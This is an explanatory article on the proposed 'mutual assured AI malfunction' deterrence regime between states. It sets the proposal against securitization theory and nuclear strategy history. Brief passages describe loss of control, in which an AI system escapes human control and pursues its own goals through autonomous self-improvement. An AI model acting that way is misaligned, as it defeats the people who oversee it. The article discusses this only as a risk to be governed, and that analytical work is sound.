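# Mutual assured AI malfunction and the securitization of AI risk

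## Securitization and deterrence explained

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage projects that attempt it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025. Governments can treat a danger to everyone as a shared problem and hold back together, or treat it as a reason to threaten one another. On the securitization reading, MAIM recasts a shared danger as a national security threat and justifies coercion between states. Whether that reading is fair depends on what securitization is and on what kind of threat MAIM relies on. Scholars in Copenhagen developed the vocabulary of securitization, while that of threats comes from Cold War strategists.

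Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. If each generation is a better researcher than the last, and no step depends on a human, progress could speed up sharply and a small lead could become a large one. Loss of control means that humans can no longer meaningfully control an AI system. A superintelligence controlled by the government that owns it endangers that government's rivals. Without that control, it endangers its owner as well, so people in Washington and Beijing would have the same reason to fear an uncontrolled superintelligence.

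### How an issue becomes a security matter

At the end of the Cold War, security scholars disagreed about what their field should cover. Some wanted to limit it to military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. Ole Wæver, then at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, thought the broader definition had no clear limit. He asked instead how an issue comes to count as a security issue. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) gave the full answer in *Security*, the founding text of the Copenhagen School.

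*Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, defines securitization as presenting an issue as a threat to something's survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The process starts with a securitizing actor, who may be a head of government, a bureaucracy, a lobby or a pressure group. The actor names a referent object, the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake, which is usually the state but sometimes a nation's identity or a civilization. The actor then claims that some issue will destroy this object unless somebody acts at once and outside the usual rules. This is called a securitizing move. It succeeds only if the audience, meaning those whose acceptance the actor needs, such as a government, a legislature or a public, accepts both the description of the threat and the extraordinary measures.

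The Covid-19 pandemic is a familiar case of securitization. In the spring of 2020, many governments warned that the virus would overwhelm hospitals and kill many people. Parliaments and publics mostly accepted the claim, along with stay-at-home orders that few would have tolerated a few months before. Sweden relied far more on voluntary compliance. *The Swedish Covid-19 strategy and voluntary compliance* examines whether that was a failed securitization or a different way of managing an emergency.

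A securitizing claim has to concern survival because survival comes before everything else. Wæver (1995) reasoned in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that if a state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, all its other questions become irrelevant. Whoever persuades an audience that survival is at stake can therefore set aside budgets, laws and debate. Much military activity does not involve such a claim. Barry Buzan told Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada in an interview that Denmark's dispatch of peacekeepers to Bosnia was normal politics and not a security issue for Denmark.

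*Practicing security*, an article on river disputes in Himalayan South Asia, cites passages in the 1998 book under which securitization does not require anyone to adopt an emergency measure. The argument only has to be persuasive enough to give such measures a platform. This looser test suits the study of deterrence because a successful deterrent threat is not carried out.

### Security as something done with words

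Wæver took his mechanism from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an act instead of describing something. Saying "I do" at a wedding or naming a ship is such an act, and it makes little sense to ask whether the words are true. Wæver thought "security" works this way when a state's representative says it. The official moves an issue into a special category and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver developed the idea by studying Cold War Europe, where communist regimes regarded almost any social contact with the West as a potential danger to the system and could use that as a pretext for repression. The act can also fail. By Wæver's account, the regimes collapsed from the centre in 1989 because nobody there was still willing to issue the call to order.

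Securitization theory concerns a claim and its reception, so scholars can apply it whether or not the threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that calling an issue securitized means people were persuaded by its portrayal as a threat to a state's survival, and leaves open whether it truly is one. A minister who warns of invasion while foreign tanks are crossing the border is making a securitizing move, even though the warning is true. Showing that MAIM's proponents securitize AI would therefore not refute MAIM. One would still have to ask whose survival they invoke and what they want their audience to permit.

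Suppose country A builds a coal-fired power plant near its border with country B, and the smoke kills ten of B's citizens in an average year. Hardly anyone would expect B to bomb the plant. Now suppose A fires a missile into B and kills five people. An air strike on the launch site becomes a realistic option, though the missile killed half as many people as the plant kills in a year. The number of deaths therefore can't be what makes the missile a security matter.

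A sceptic can reply that B is being rational, because a missile, unlike smoke, is evidence of A's intentions. Wæver would partly agree. In discussing environmental damage, he observed that security, as states practise it, developed around contests of will in which one side tries to override another's sovereignty. Pollution is rarely anyone's aim, so it fits that practice badly, however serious the harm.

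The threat from advanced AI can be deliberate, as when a rival builds a superintelligence to dominate others, or unintended, as when developers lose control of a system. Loss of control resembles pollution in that it is a by-product no government wants, but a system that has escaped control might also pursue goals of its own. If Wæver is right about the habits of the security field, officials will recognise a rival's project as a threat more readily than an accident that could happen in any laboratory, including one in their own country.

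Members of the Copenhagen School mostly regard securitization as harmful because it narrows debate and gives people in power a tool they can use for their own ends. They prefer desecuritization, which returns an issue to ordinary bargaining; Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" That preference is easier to share when the issue is migration than when it is human survival. Buzan saw why environmentalists wanted the security label, since it signals danger and mobilizes people. Someone who believes that superintelligence could end human life has a decent case for some kind of emergency measures, but people can still disagree about which measures to take and on whose behalf.

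Romaniuk and Webb (2015), in *Extraordinary Measures*, a study of American drone strikes, are among several scholars who criticize the Copenhagen School for leaving unclear who the audience is and how a researcher could tell that it had accepted a claim. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, adds that securitization theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda but gives little insight into how institutions then act on the threat. Both gaps are a problem for a proposal such as MAIM, which needs several rival governments to behave in a certain way. For example, a speech in Washington may persuade Congress but be understood quite differently in Beijing.

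### When the referent object is humanity

Wæver's 1995 essay defined security too narrowly to easily include claims on behalf of humanity. "The concept of security refers to the state," he wrote, and he thought that wider uses of the word borrowed their meaning from national security. He later took a broader view. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explained that their school had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups face each other. Such groups easily construct each other as threats, whereas claims made for individuals or for the whole world have trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization on a scale above the single state, in which one overarching danger organizes many smaller securitizations.

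The Cold War and the war on terror were both macrosecuritizations in which the referent object was a civilization or a way of life and the enemy was other people. In the war on terror, by Romaniuk and Webb's count, more than 30 states sent forces to Iraq alongside American troops. The kind of macrosecuritization relevant to MAIM takes humanity itself as the referent object and points towards mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty. Both framings are already applied to AI. In the 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed, technical and scientific organizations tended to present AI as a potential threat to all of humanity, while government accounts were more compartmentalized.

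An audience is hardest to find when the threat is to all of humanity. Humanity has no parliament, so anyone who speaks for it has to persuade national governments, each answerable for its own country. In the process, a claim about humanity can become a claim about the nation. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases where states take no extraordinary action against a threat to humanity.

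The two aims do overlap. Lewis-Jones's *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) points out that neglecting humanity's survival also defeats the core purpose of national security, because states want to survive too. But it also argues that talk of national security has been used to justify nuclear deterrence and has obscured the case for protecting humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver had noticed a similar tension. In a line quoted by Romaniuk and Webb, they called the securitization of nuclear weapons a counterpoint to "the securitization of the other side embodied in deterrence theory". People who feared the bomb could therefore want the opposite policy on the same missiles from people who feared the Soviet Union.

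### The vocabulary of threats

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents how heavily writers on AI have borrowed from nuclear strategy. Several of the borrowed words have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

Deterrence means using threats to keep someone from starting an act. NATO members, for example, promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all in order to discourage attacks. Compellence, a term coined by the economist Thomas Schelling, means using threats to make someone stop or undo an act. In October 1962, the United States put a naval blockade around Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. Strategists usually think compellence is harder, because a government that yields to it has to reverse itself publicly, whereas a government that is deterred can say it never meant to act. Whether a threat counts as deterrence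 or compellence depends partly on when the act begins, which is clear for an invasion but much less so for a research programme that has been running for years.

Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial means ensuring that the act would fail, as when a country mines its beaches to stop a landing. Punishment means threatening harm afterwards, as when a nuclear power promises to destroy the cities of anyone who invades. Mines are in place before the attack, but a threat of punishment is harder to believe because the victim would have to carry it out when retaliation no longer saves anything.

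States that no longer trust threats to deter a rival may use force instead. A preemptive attack responds to an imminent threat. The standard example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. A preventive attack aims to stop a threat that may arise later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating. The boundary between the two depends on how much warning a state expects, and a state that expects none will be tempted to call almost any early strike preemptive.

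### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. It rests on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find. Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side destroys 95 percent of the other's in a surprise attack. The remaining 50 could still wreck dozens of the attacker's cities, and nothing the attacker gained would be worth that loss. So neither side has a good reason to strike first, and neither has to launch in a hurry for fear of losing its weapons on the ground.

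MAD also requires mutual vulnerability, meaning that both populations stay exposed to attack. If one side could shoot down those last fifty warheads, it could attack and escape the consequences, so a missile shield can alarm a rival as much as a new missile. MAD deters by punishment rather than denial. In *The Evolution of International Security Studies*, Buzan and Hansen describe nuclear deterrence as the art of avoiding war without suffering military defeat or coercion. Under MAD, each government does this by leaving its own people within the other's reach. Two states are in this condition once each can destroy the other's cities but not its nuclear forces, even if they have signed no treaty and neither government approves.

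## What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose

Unlike MAD, which took hold between two states that already had nuclear weapons, MAIM concerns a technology that nobody has built yet. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 and revised it in April. When an interviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, asked why they had chosen that moment, Hendrycks pointed to how quickly the new reasoning models were improving out of public view.

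Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that states might race for dominance, terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons or attack infrastructure, and AI systems might slip from human control. They think governments will manage all three dangers best by viewing AI "through a national security lens". They propose MAIM to address the race between states and, in part, the loss of control, because a state that rushes is more likely to have an accident.

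### The argument

The case for MAIM has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival controls it.
2. States will not wait for a rival to finish such a project. They will act to stop it.
3. Large AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect.
4. So a state that bids for a strategic monopoly, a lead big enough to dominate all others, can expect its rivals to disable the project.

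The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents the first premise as a dilemma, since a state that builds superintelligence must either keep control of it or lose it. (Hendrycks directs the Center, a research nonprofit.)

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that a controlled superintelligence might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent would still work. A strategic monopoly would overturn the nuclear balance too. Possible routes include sensors that locate hidden submarines, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops whatever survives a first strike. Any of these would remove the surviving warheads on which MAD depends. Hendrycks and colleagues worry less about any particular weapon than about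 the speed of invention, since a superintelligence could accelerate all later military research. They compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

The danger of losing control comes mainly from intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. At that rate, AI would advance by more than a year's ordinary progress during a six-week safety review. Governments racing each other would have a strong incentive to skip the review.

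The dilemma is persuasive partly because governments don't have to agree about how hard it is to control AI. Officials who think control is easy will fear domination, and officials who think it is impossible will fear catastrophe. But they must all believe that superintelligence is possible and that a rival might get there well ahead of them. If a state could share in its rival's superintelligence, it would have less reason to fear domination, but an accident would be just as dangerous. That is why Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja, replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), expect a recursion to worry a state's allies as well as its enemies.

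Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will not wait for a rival to build superintelligence. In their view, no authority stands above states, so each must look after its own security and cannot rely on another's promises. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise that a superintelligence was for peaceful use only. They add that sabotage would require little change in bureaucratic habits, because intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it. As a precedent, the original paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war while it still had no atomic bomb.

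Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable, partly because of their size. Frontier AI development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large datacenters that give off a great deal of heat. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that rivals would sabotage a bid for monopoly. For deterrence to work, the would-be monopolist must also foresee the sabotage and decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this can happen without lengthy treaty negotiations, as long as states recognize the situation they are in. That condition is still demanding, because a president who doubts that superintelligence is possible won't expect anyone to attack over it, and may keep funding the project that provokes the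 attack.

In Cold War terms, mutual assured AI malfunction is mostly deterrence by denial. A state racing to build superintelligence would fail to get it and would lose the money and time it had spent, but its cities would survive. This threat is much milder than the one behind mutual assured destruction, and it is an open question whether it is strong enough to deter anyone.

### A description and a recommendation

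*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM is already the default condition among states that can sabotage each other's AI projects and have reason to, whether or not they have a name for it. It also proposes that these states preserve the condition and make it safer.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang vary in how strongly they claim that MAIM describes the present. They write in the abstract that it "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", in the executive summary that the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic, and in the introduction that a parallel form of deterrence "could emerge". If MAIM already exists, a government that ignores it is mistaken about its current situation. But if it only could emerge, somebody has to bring it about, and they need to justify doing so on its merits.

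The paper's supporters have mostly treated it as a programme for action. Varun Krovi, who runs the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called it "not a theoretical exercise" but "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. Hendrycks announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in the post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2025). One commenter there admired its candour but complained that it repeatedly presented what its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

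That complaint has some force, because deterrence depends on what governments believe. If enough officials in Washington and Beijing read that rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance, they may start planning for it, which would make the description more accurate. But a claim can be self-fulfilling and still be correct. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can also fairly say that a situation that exists by default may still need to be maintained and protected from those who would undermine it.

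The original paper uses MAIM as the name for the default situation. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were instead calling the default "unstructured preemption", an impulse towards sabotage that states could redirect into MAIM with the right stabilizing measures. Because this impulse would exist without MAIM, they can answer critics who blame MAIM for the risk of war by attributing that risk to the race for superintelligence. The change also weakens the claim that MAIM already exists, though they allow for minimal forms that need no new treaties, alongside more stable forms with verification and enforcement.

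### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a five-rung escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts by severity that strategists use to think about how a conflict might grow and where it might stop. The first rung is espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, which degrades a project without revealing who did it, or even that anyone did. The third is overt cyberattacks to disrupt the project. The fourth is kinetic attacks, or physical strikes on datacenters, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider "likely unnecessary". The fifth is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or moves onto the existing ladders for conventional and nuclear war.

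Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. Espionage doesn't count as one because it only gathers information, but every higher step of escalation depends on it. A state that doesn't know what its rival is doing can't tell which project to disable or when.

The middle of the escalation ladder relies on denial, such as a cyberattack that halts a project, whereas the top relies on punishment, through threats against the rival's other assets. Hendrycks and colleagues see such threats as a way to deter even a project that other states cannot reach. But they also mean that a conflict over a computing facility could turn into an ordinary war.

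### Why not protect the datacenter?

A state that wanted a strategic monopoly could try to protect its project by building its datacenter underground. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that no one can currently defend a datacenter above ground from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard datacenter and would push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a standard datacenter took 18 months, a buried one would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. A rival building above ground could go through several generations of chips in that time.

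Money for a bunker would come partly out of the budget for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be harder than cooling the smaller installations that exist, and replacing its chips later would be difficult. Rivals would have years to interfere with the bunker's construction, and once finished it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Because this argument relies on cost and delay, it works best against a state in a hurry. It works less well against a patient government that starts digging early, or one that expects its rivals to be slow as well. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would hurt even a determined racer, because hardening a project takes resources away from research. They also think that if a state fortified its project while refusing to negotiate or allow inspections, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions.

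### Maintaining the standoff

The model for keeping MAIM stable is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences and so remained vulnerable to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that states will not fortify their AI datacenters. They fear that even a rumour of fortification could lead a government to believe its rival was about to rush to build superintelligence.

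Another measure is to clarify the escalation ladder. Each state should know which actions would provoke its rivals and how they would respond, so that it doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. The obvious trigger is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja say the paper singled out as worth deterring. They don't think the line has to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a military response, yet no rival seems willing to test the limit. Governments can clarify a vague line by talking, and in the worst case a state could use mild sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far.

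Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to get better at disabling AI projects with cyberattacks, so that they have less need of missiles, and to build large datacenters in remote places. A strike on a remote datacenter would kill few people, which is the same reason Cold War planners put missile silos far from cities. But such a strike would also be easier to order, so remote siting may make attacks more likely. This partly helps deterrence, because a rival is more likely to believe a threat that the state making it could bear to carry out.

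A state also needs to distinguish a dangerous project from a datacenter that runs chatbots. Espionage helps only partly, and a state that makes a mistake could attack a harmless business. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency, including inspections. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Threatening to sabotage a rival unless it becomes more transparent goes beyond deterrence to compellence.

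Governments and companies will resist inspectors who might leave with their secrets. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests letting AI systems do the inspecting, an idea it calls speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI verifier would examine code inside the facility and report only a "single-bit" signal, in effect a yes or a no, on whether the project was keeping to its declared limits. Human inspectors can't do this as easily, because they remember what they have seen. But both sides would have to trust the verifier, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

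Hendrycks and colleagues also raise the idea of joint off-switches, which would let more than one state shut a project down. Such a switch could make a maiming attack unnecessary. It would also require a larger concession from a government than any of the other measures, because the project's owner would have to give a rival, in advance, the power to stop it.

Nearly all these measures call for states to keep their most valuable AI projects visible to their rivals, vulnerable to them, or both. A state that adopted them would give up available protection, as the signatories of the ABM Treaty did. That makes sense only if the state expects its rivals to do the same and fears their unchecked progress more than their interference.

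### The other two pillars

MAIM is one part of a three-part strategy. The second part is nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Deterrence does little against groups with no datacenters to lose, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to restrict what such groups can obtain. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, recording who owns them, monitoring datacenters around the clock and enforcing export controls more strongly. Developers would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and build in safeguards against requests for help with weapons.

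Nonproliferation and MAIM require different levels of security for model weights. Perfect security would keep out terrorists, but also rival intelligence services, whose access helps to sustain MAIM. In a LessWrong post, Hendrycks advises developers to concentrate on security against terrorists and insiders. He calls protection against the most capable states a "remarkably daunting task" and argues that it is much less crucial. This advice follows from a strategy that relies on rivals remaining exposed to each other, though most security officials would find it strange.

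The third pillar is competitiveness. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to adopt AI in their armed forces and economies, manufacture advanced chips at home in case of a crisis over Taiwan, and make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. They also recommend legal rules for AI agents and measures to cushion the political effects of automation. One stated aim is to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront, which is relevant to the question of whose survival the proposal protects.

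A state that follows this advice will try to get ahead in AI while promising not to get too far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat the two as compatible because they object to bids for monopoly, and to recursion in particular, but accept ordinary competition. A rival may struggle to tell the difference, because a country that is building chip factories, recruiting top researchers and putting AI into its weapons looks much the same from outside whether it wants prosperity or supremacy. The plan therefore depends heavily on its transparency measures, which are its least developed part.

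### The strategies it rejects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present what they call a multipolar strategy as an alternative to three others. One of these, the hands-off strategy, would leave AI developers, chips and models unrestricted, on the theory that regulation slows innovation and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider it a serious security policy, since it would let adversaries and terrorists buy the same chips and download the same models as everyone else.

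Under the moratorium strategy, developers would stop work, either now or when their systems showed certain hazardous abilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that armed forces want those same abilities. If a test showed that a model was very good at hacking, safety researchers would be alarmed, but military planners would be at least as interested. Without verification, each state would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would therefore continue its own work.

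MAIM would restrict some of the same things as a moratorium. If it worked, no state would attempt a recursion, at least for a while. They differ in how they would be enforced. Supporters of a moratorium hope states will keep an agreement because they see the danger, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think agreements will fail without the threat of force. This view still leaves room for a treaty with strong verification and penalties, which would be neither a voluntary pause nor quite what MAIM describes. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for such a treaty when they present deterrence as support for enforceable agreements.

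MAIM directly opposes the monopoly strategy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop highly capable AI. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* explains why Hendrycks thinks such a project would fail. Rivals would easily find and sabotage its datacenters. Many researchers at American laboratories have backgrounds or family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. Securing the project against a superpower would take so much time and money that it would slow American AI down. Under this part of the proposal, the United States, the country best placed to try for a monopoly, would give up the attempt.

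### Where it is supposed to lead

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they are better able to verify. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't rule out building superintelligence. If humanity does attempt a recursion, they write, it should take place in a controlled environment with extensive preparation and oversight, and without the competitive pressure that leads people to accept high risks.

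*Superintelligence Strategy* ends by sketching how several states might come to supervise a slow recursion together. AI makes countries richer, trade gives them more to lose from conflict, and relations between the great powers improve. The states then run the project with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. MAIM's role is to provide time for this to happen. The paper explains much better how threats could prevent a race than how states that have spent years threatening each other would come to trust one another with a shared project.

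### Changes of wording

The executive summary that Hendrycks posted in March 2025 stated that, to secure their own survival, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April revision, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The revision replaces sabotage with the threat of sabotage. It also narrows the targets from competing projects, which might have included a rival's laboratory simply because it was good, to destabilizing ones.

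The revision was probably more a clarification than a retreat. The week the paper was released, the authors had already written in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter included both threatened and actual sabotage in the phrase "threaten or employ preventive sabotage". The April abstract still defines MAIM by sabotage that rivals carry out.

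In a set of questions and answers attached to the paper, Hendrycks and his colleagues say they do not advocate attacks on AI projects, and much of the text supports this. They hope the threat will make attacks unnecessary, and several of their measures are meant to keep any attack small. But a threat deters only if the state making it is ready to act, and they do recommend that readiness. A table in the paper lists preparing cyberattacks on AI datacenters among the technical tasks of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja later went further, writing that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were autonomously engineering the next generation of AI. In effect, Hendrycks and his colleagues advocate the threat and hope never to see it carried out, and most defenders of nuclear deterrence would describe their own position the same way.

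According to the paper's conclusion, a state that pursues a strategic monopoly can expect "a retaliatory response from rivals". But when critics objected that MAIM could not provide retaliation as reliable as MAD's, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation". Rivals would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. The two statements are compatible if "retaliatory" loosely means a response to the bid for monopoly itself. The later account fits the rest of the argument better, because a state that waited for its rival to use a superintelligence against it might be unable to respond.

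Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD pedagogical and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAD, a government can do nothing while its rival builds more missiles, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival completes a superintelligence, because afterwards it is too late.

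## How mutual annihilation became national strategy

In 1946 the United States proposed to give up the bomb and put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international body. About twenty years later its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was telling Congress what fraction of the Soviet population American missiles had to be able to kill. The securitization reading of MAIM assumes that AI policy could change in the same way, so it matters what changed between those dates and why.

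### The plans of 1946

In June 1945, before anyone had used the bomb, a committee of physicists under James Franck warned Washington that it could not keep its discoveries secret for long and that an arms race would follow. That November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control, arguing that the weapon was more destructive than any before it, that no adequate military defence against it existed, and that no nation could keep a monopoly.

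President Truman's government asked a board of consultants, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how control could function. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), named after the two officials who oversaw the work, the consultants unanimously rejected the obvious method, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Producing nuclear fuel and producing bomb material are largely the same activity, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, checking people as well as instruments. The consultants called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty". Each country would suspect the others of cheating, and the suspicion would give it a reason to cheat first.

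The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving nations free to do the safe work under licence. Because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light" whatever its purpose. The consultants admitted that their plan would hasten the end of the American monopoly, which they expected to disappear anyway.

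Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties for violators. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he offered his "Fellow Citizens of the World" a choice "between the quick and the dead". He wanted punishment to be swift and certain, with no veto to protect violators. The UN Charter let any of the five great powers block action against itself, and Baruch thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

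The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal to ban the bomb first. Neither side changed its position for six months. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed.

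According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States believed that Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe while its own conventional forces were rapidly demobilizing, and it refused to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive, which holds Soviet documents on the plan.

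Leaders in 1946 did not put humanity first. Baruch's plan would have left the United States with the only bombs during the transition, while other countries opened their mines and laboratories. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The plan also relied on force, with punishment at its centre. But Baruch wanted a common authority to define the offence, and an American violator would in principle have faced the same penalty as a Soviet one.

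### Assured destruction

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1950s both it and the United States had hydrogen bombs. American strategists already had a theory of what to do with such weapons. In 1946, the year of Baruch's speech, Bernard Brodie had argued that the main purpose of armed forces had changed from winning wars to averting them.

McNamara, who ran the Pentagon from 1961 to 1968, at first preferred a strategy of striking Soviet forces and sparing cities. But every new Soviet missile was a new target, so the Air Force could always argue for more missiles. An American force able to destroy Soviet missiles also looked to Soviet leaders like preparation for a first strike. McNamara moved instead to "assured destruction", which required only enough surviving weapons to inflict unacceptable damage in return.

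To plan a force on that basis, he had to say how much damage was unacceptable. In 1965 he told Congress that the Soviet Union would find it intolerable to lose a quarter to a third of its population and about two-thirds of its industry. By 1968 he had lowered the requirement to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. His analysts assumed a Soviet population of 247 million, so the lower standard meant being able to kill between 49 and 62 million people.

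The numbers did not come from any knowledge of what Soviet leaders could bear. Pentagon analysts had estimated the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

Once the largest cities were destroyed, each additional warhead would have done less damage. Going from 400 to 800 warheads would have raised the share of industry destroyed by one percentage point. McNamara's criteria were roughly at the point where extra warheads stopped adding much destruction, and he used them to limit the Air Force to 1,000 Minuteman missiles when some of its generals wanted several thousand.

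Assured destruction was therefore partly a budgeting rule that restrained the military. It was a poor guide to how the United States would fight, because the war plans still aimed many weapons at military targets. It also did not hold down the total number of American warheads, which reached about 31,000 in 1967, though many were for battlefield use. Daniel Deudney, in a chapter published by the Global Governance Forum (2024), puts the explosive power of the world's nuclear weapons at several tonnes of TNT per person.

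The declaration of November 1945 cited the lack of any defence against the bomb as a reason to take it out of national hands. By the late 1960s, American strategy relied on that lack of defence. McNamara accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and came to regard this as fairly stable. Donald Brennan, a strategist who favoured missile defence, popularized the acronym MAD to ridicule the strategy.

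### Why states fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears wanted to know why states so often fail to act against dangers that threaten everyone. He finished his dissertation on macrosecuritization failure shortly before his death in 2023. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay that applies his theory to AI, quotes his definition of the term in full. The definition covers only dangers that someone with a reasonable claim to legitimacy has warned about.

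Sears examined ten attempts to present an issue as an existential threat to humanity. Four had at least partial success: nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause). The other six were international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. He studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

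His explanation centres on whether the great powers agree. Within each power, people who present the issue as a threat to humanity compete with people who present it as a matter of national survival. The first group recommends mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty, while the second recommends military strength and a favourable balance of power. When the second group prevails, leaders fear their rivals more than the shared danger, and the great powers can't agree.

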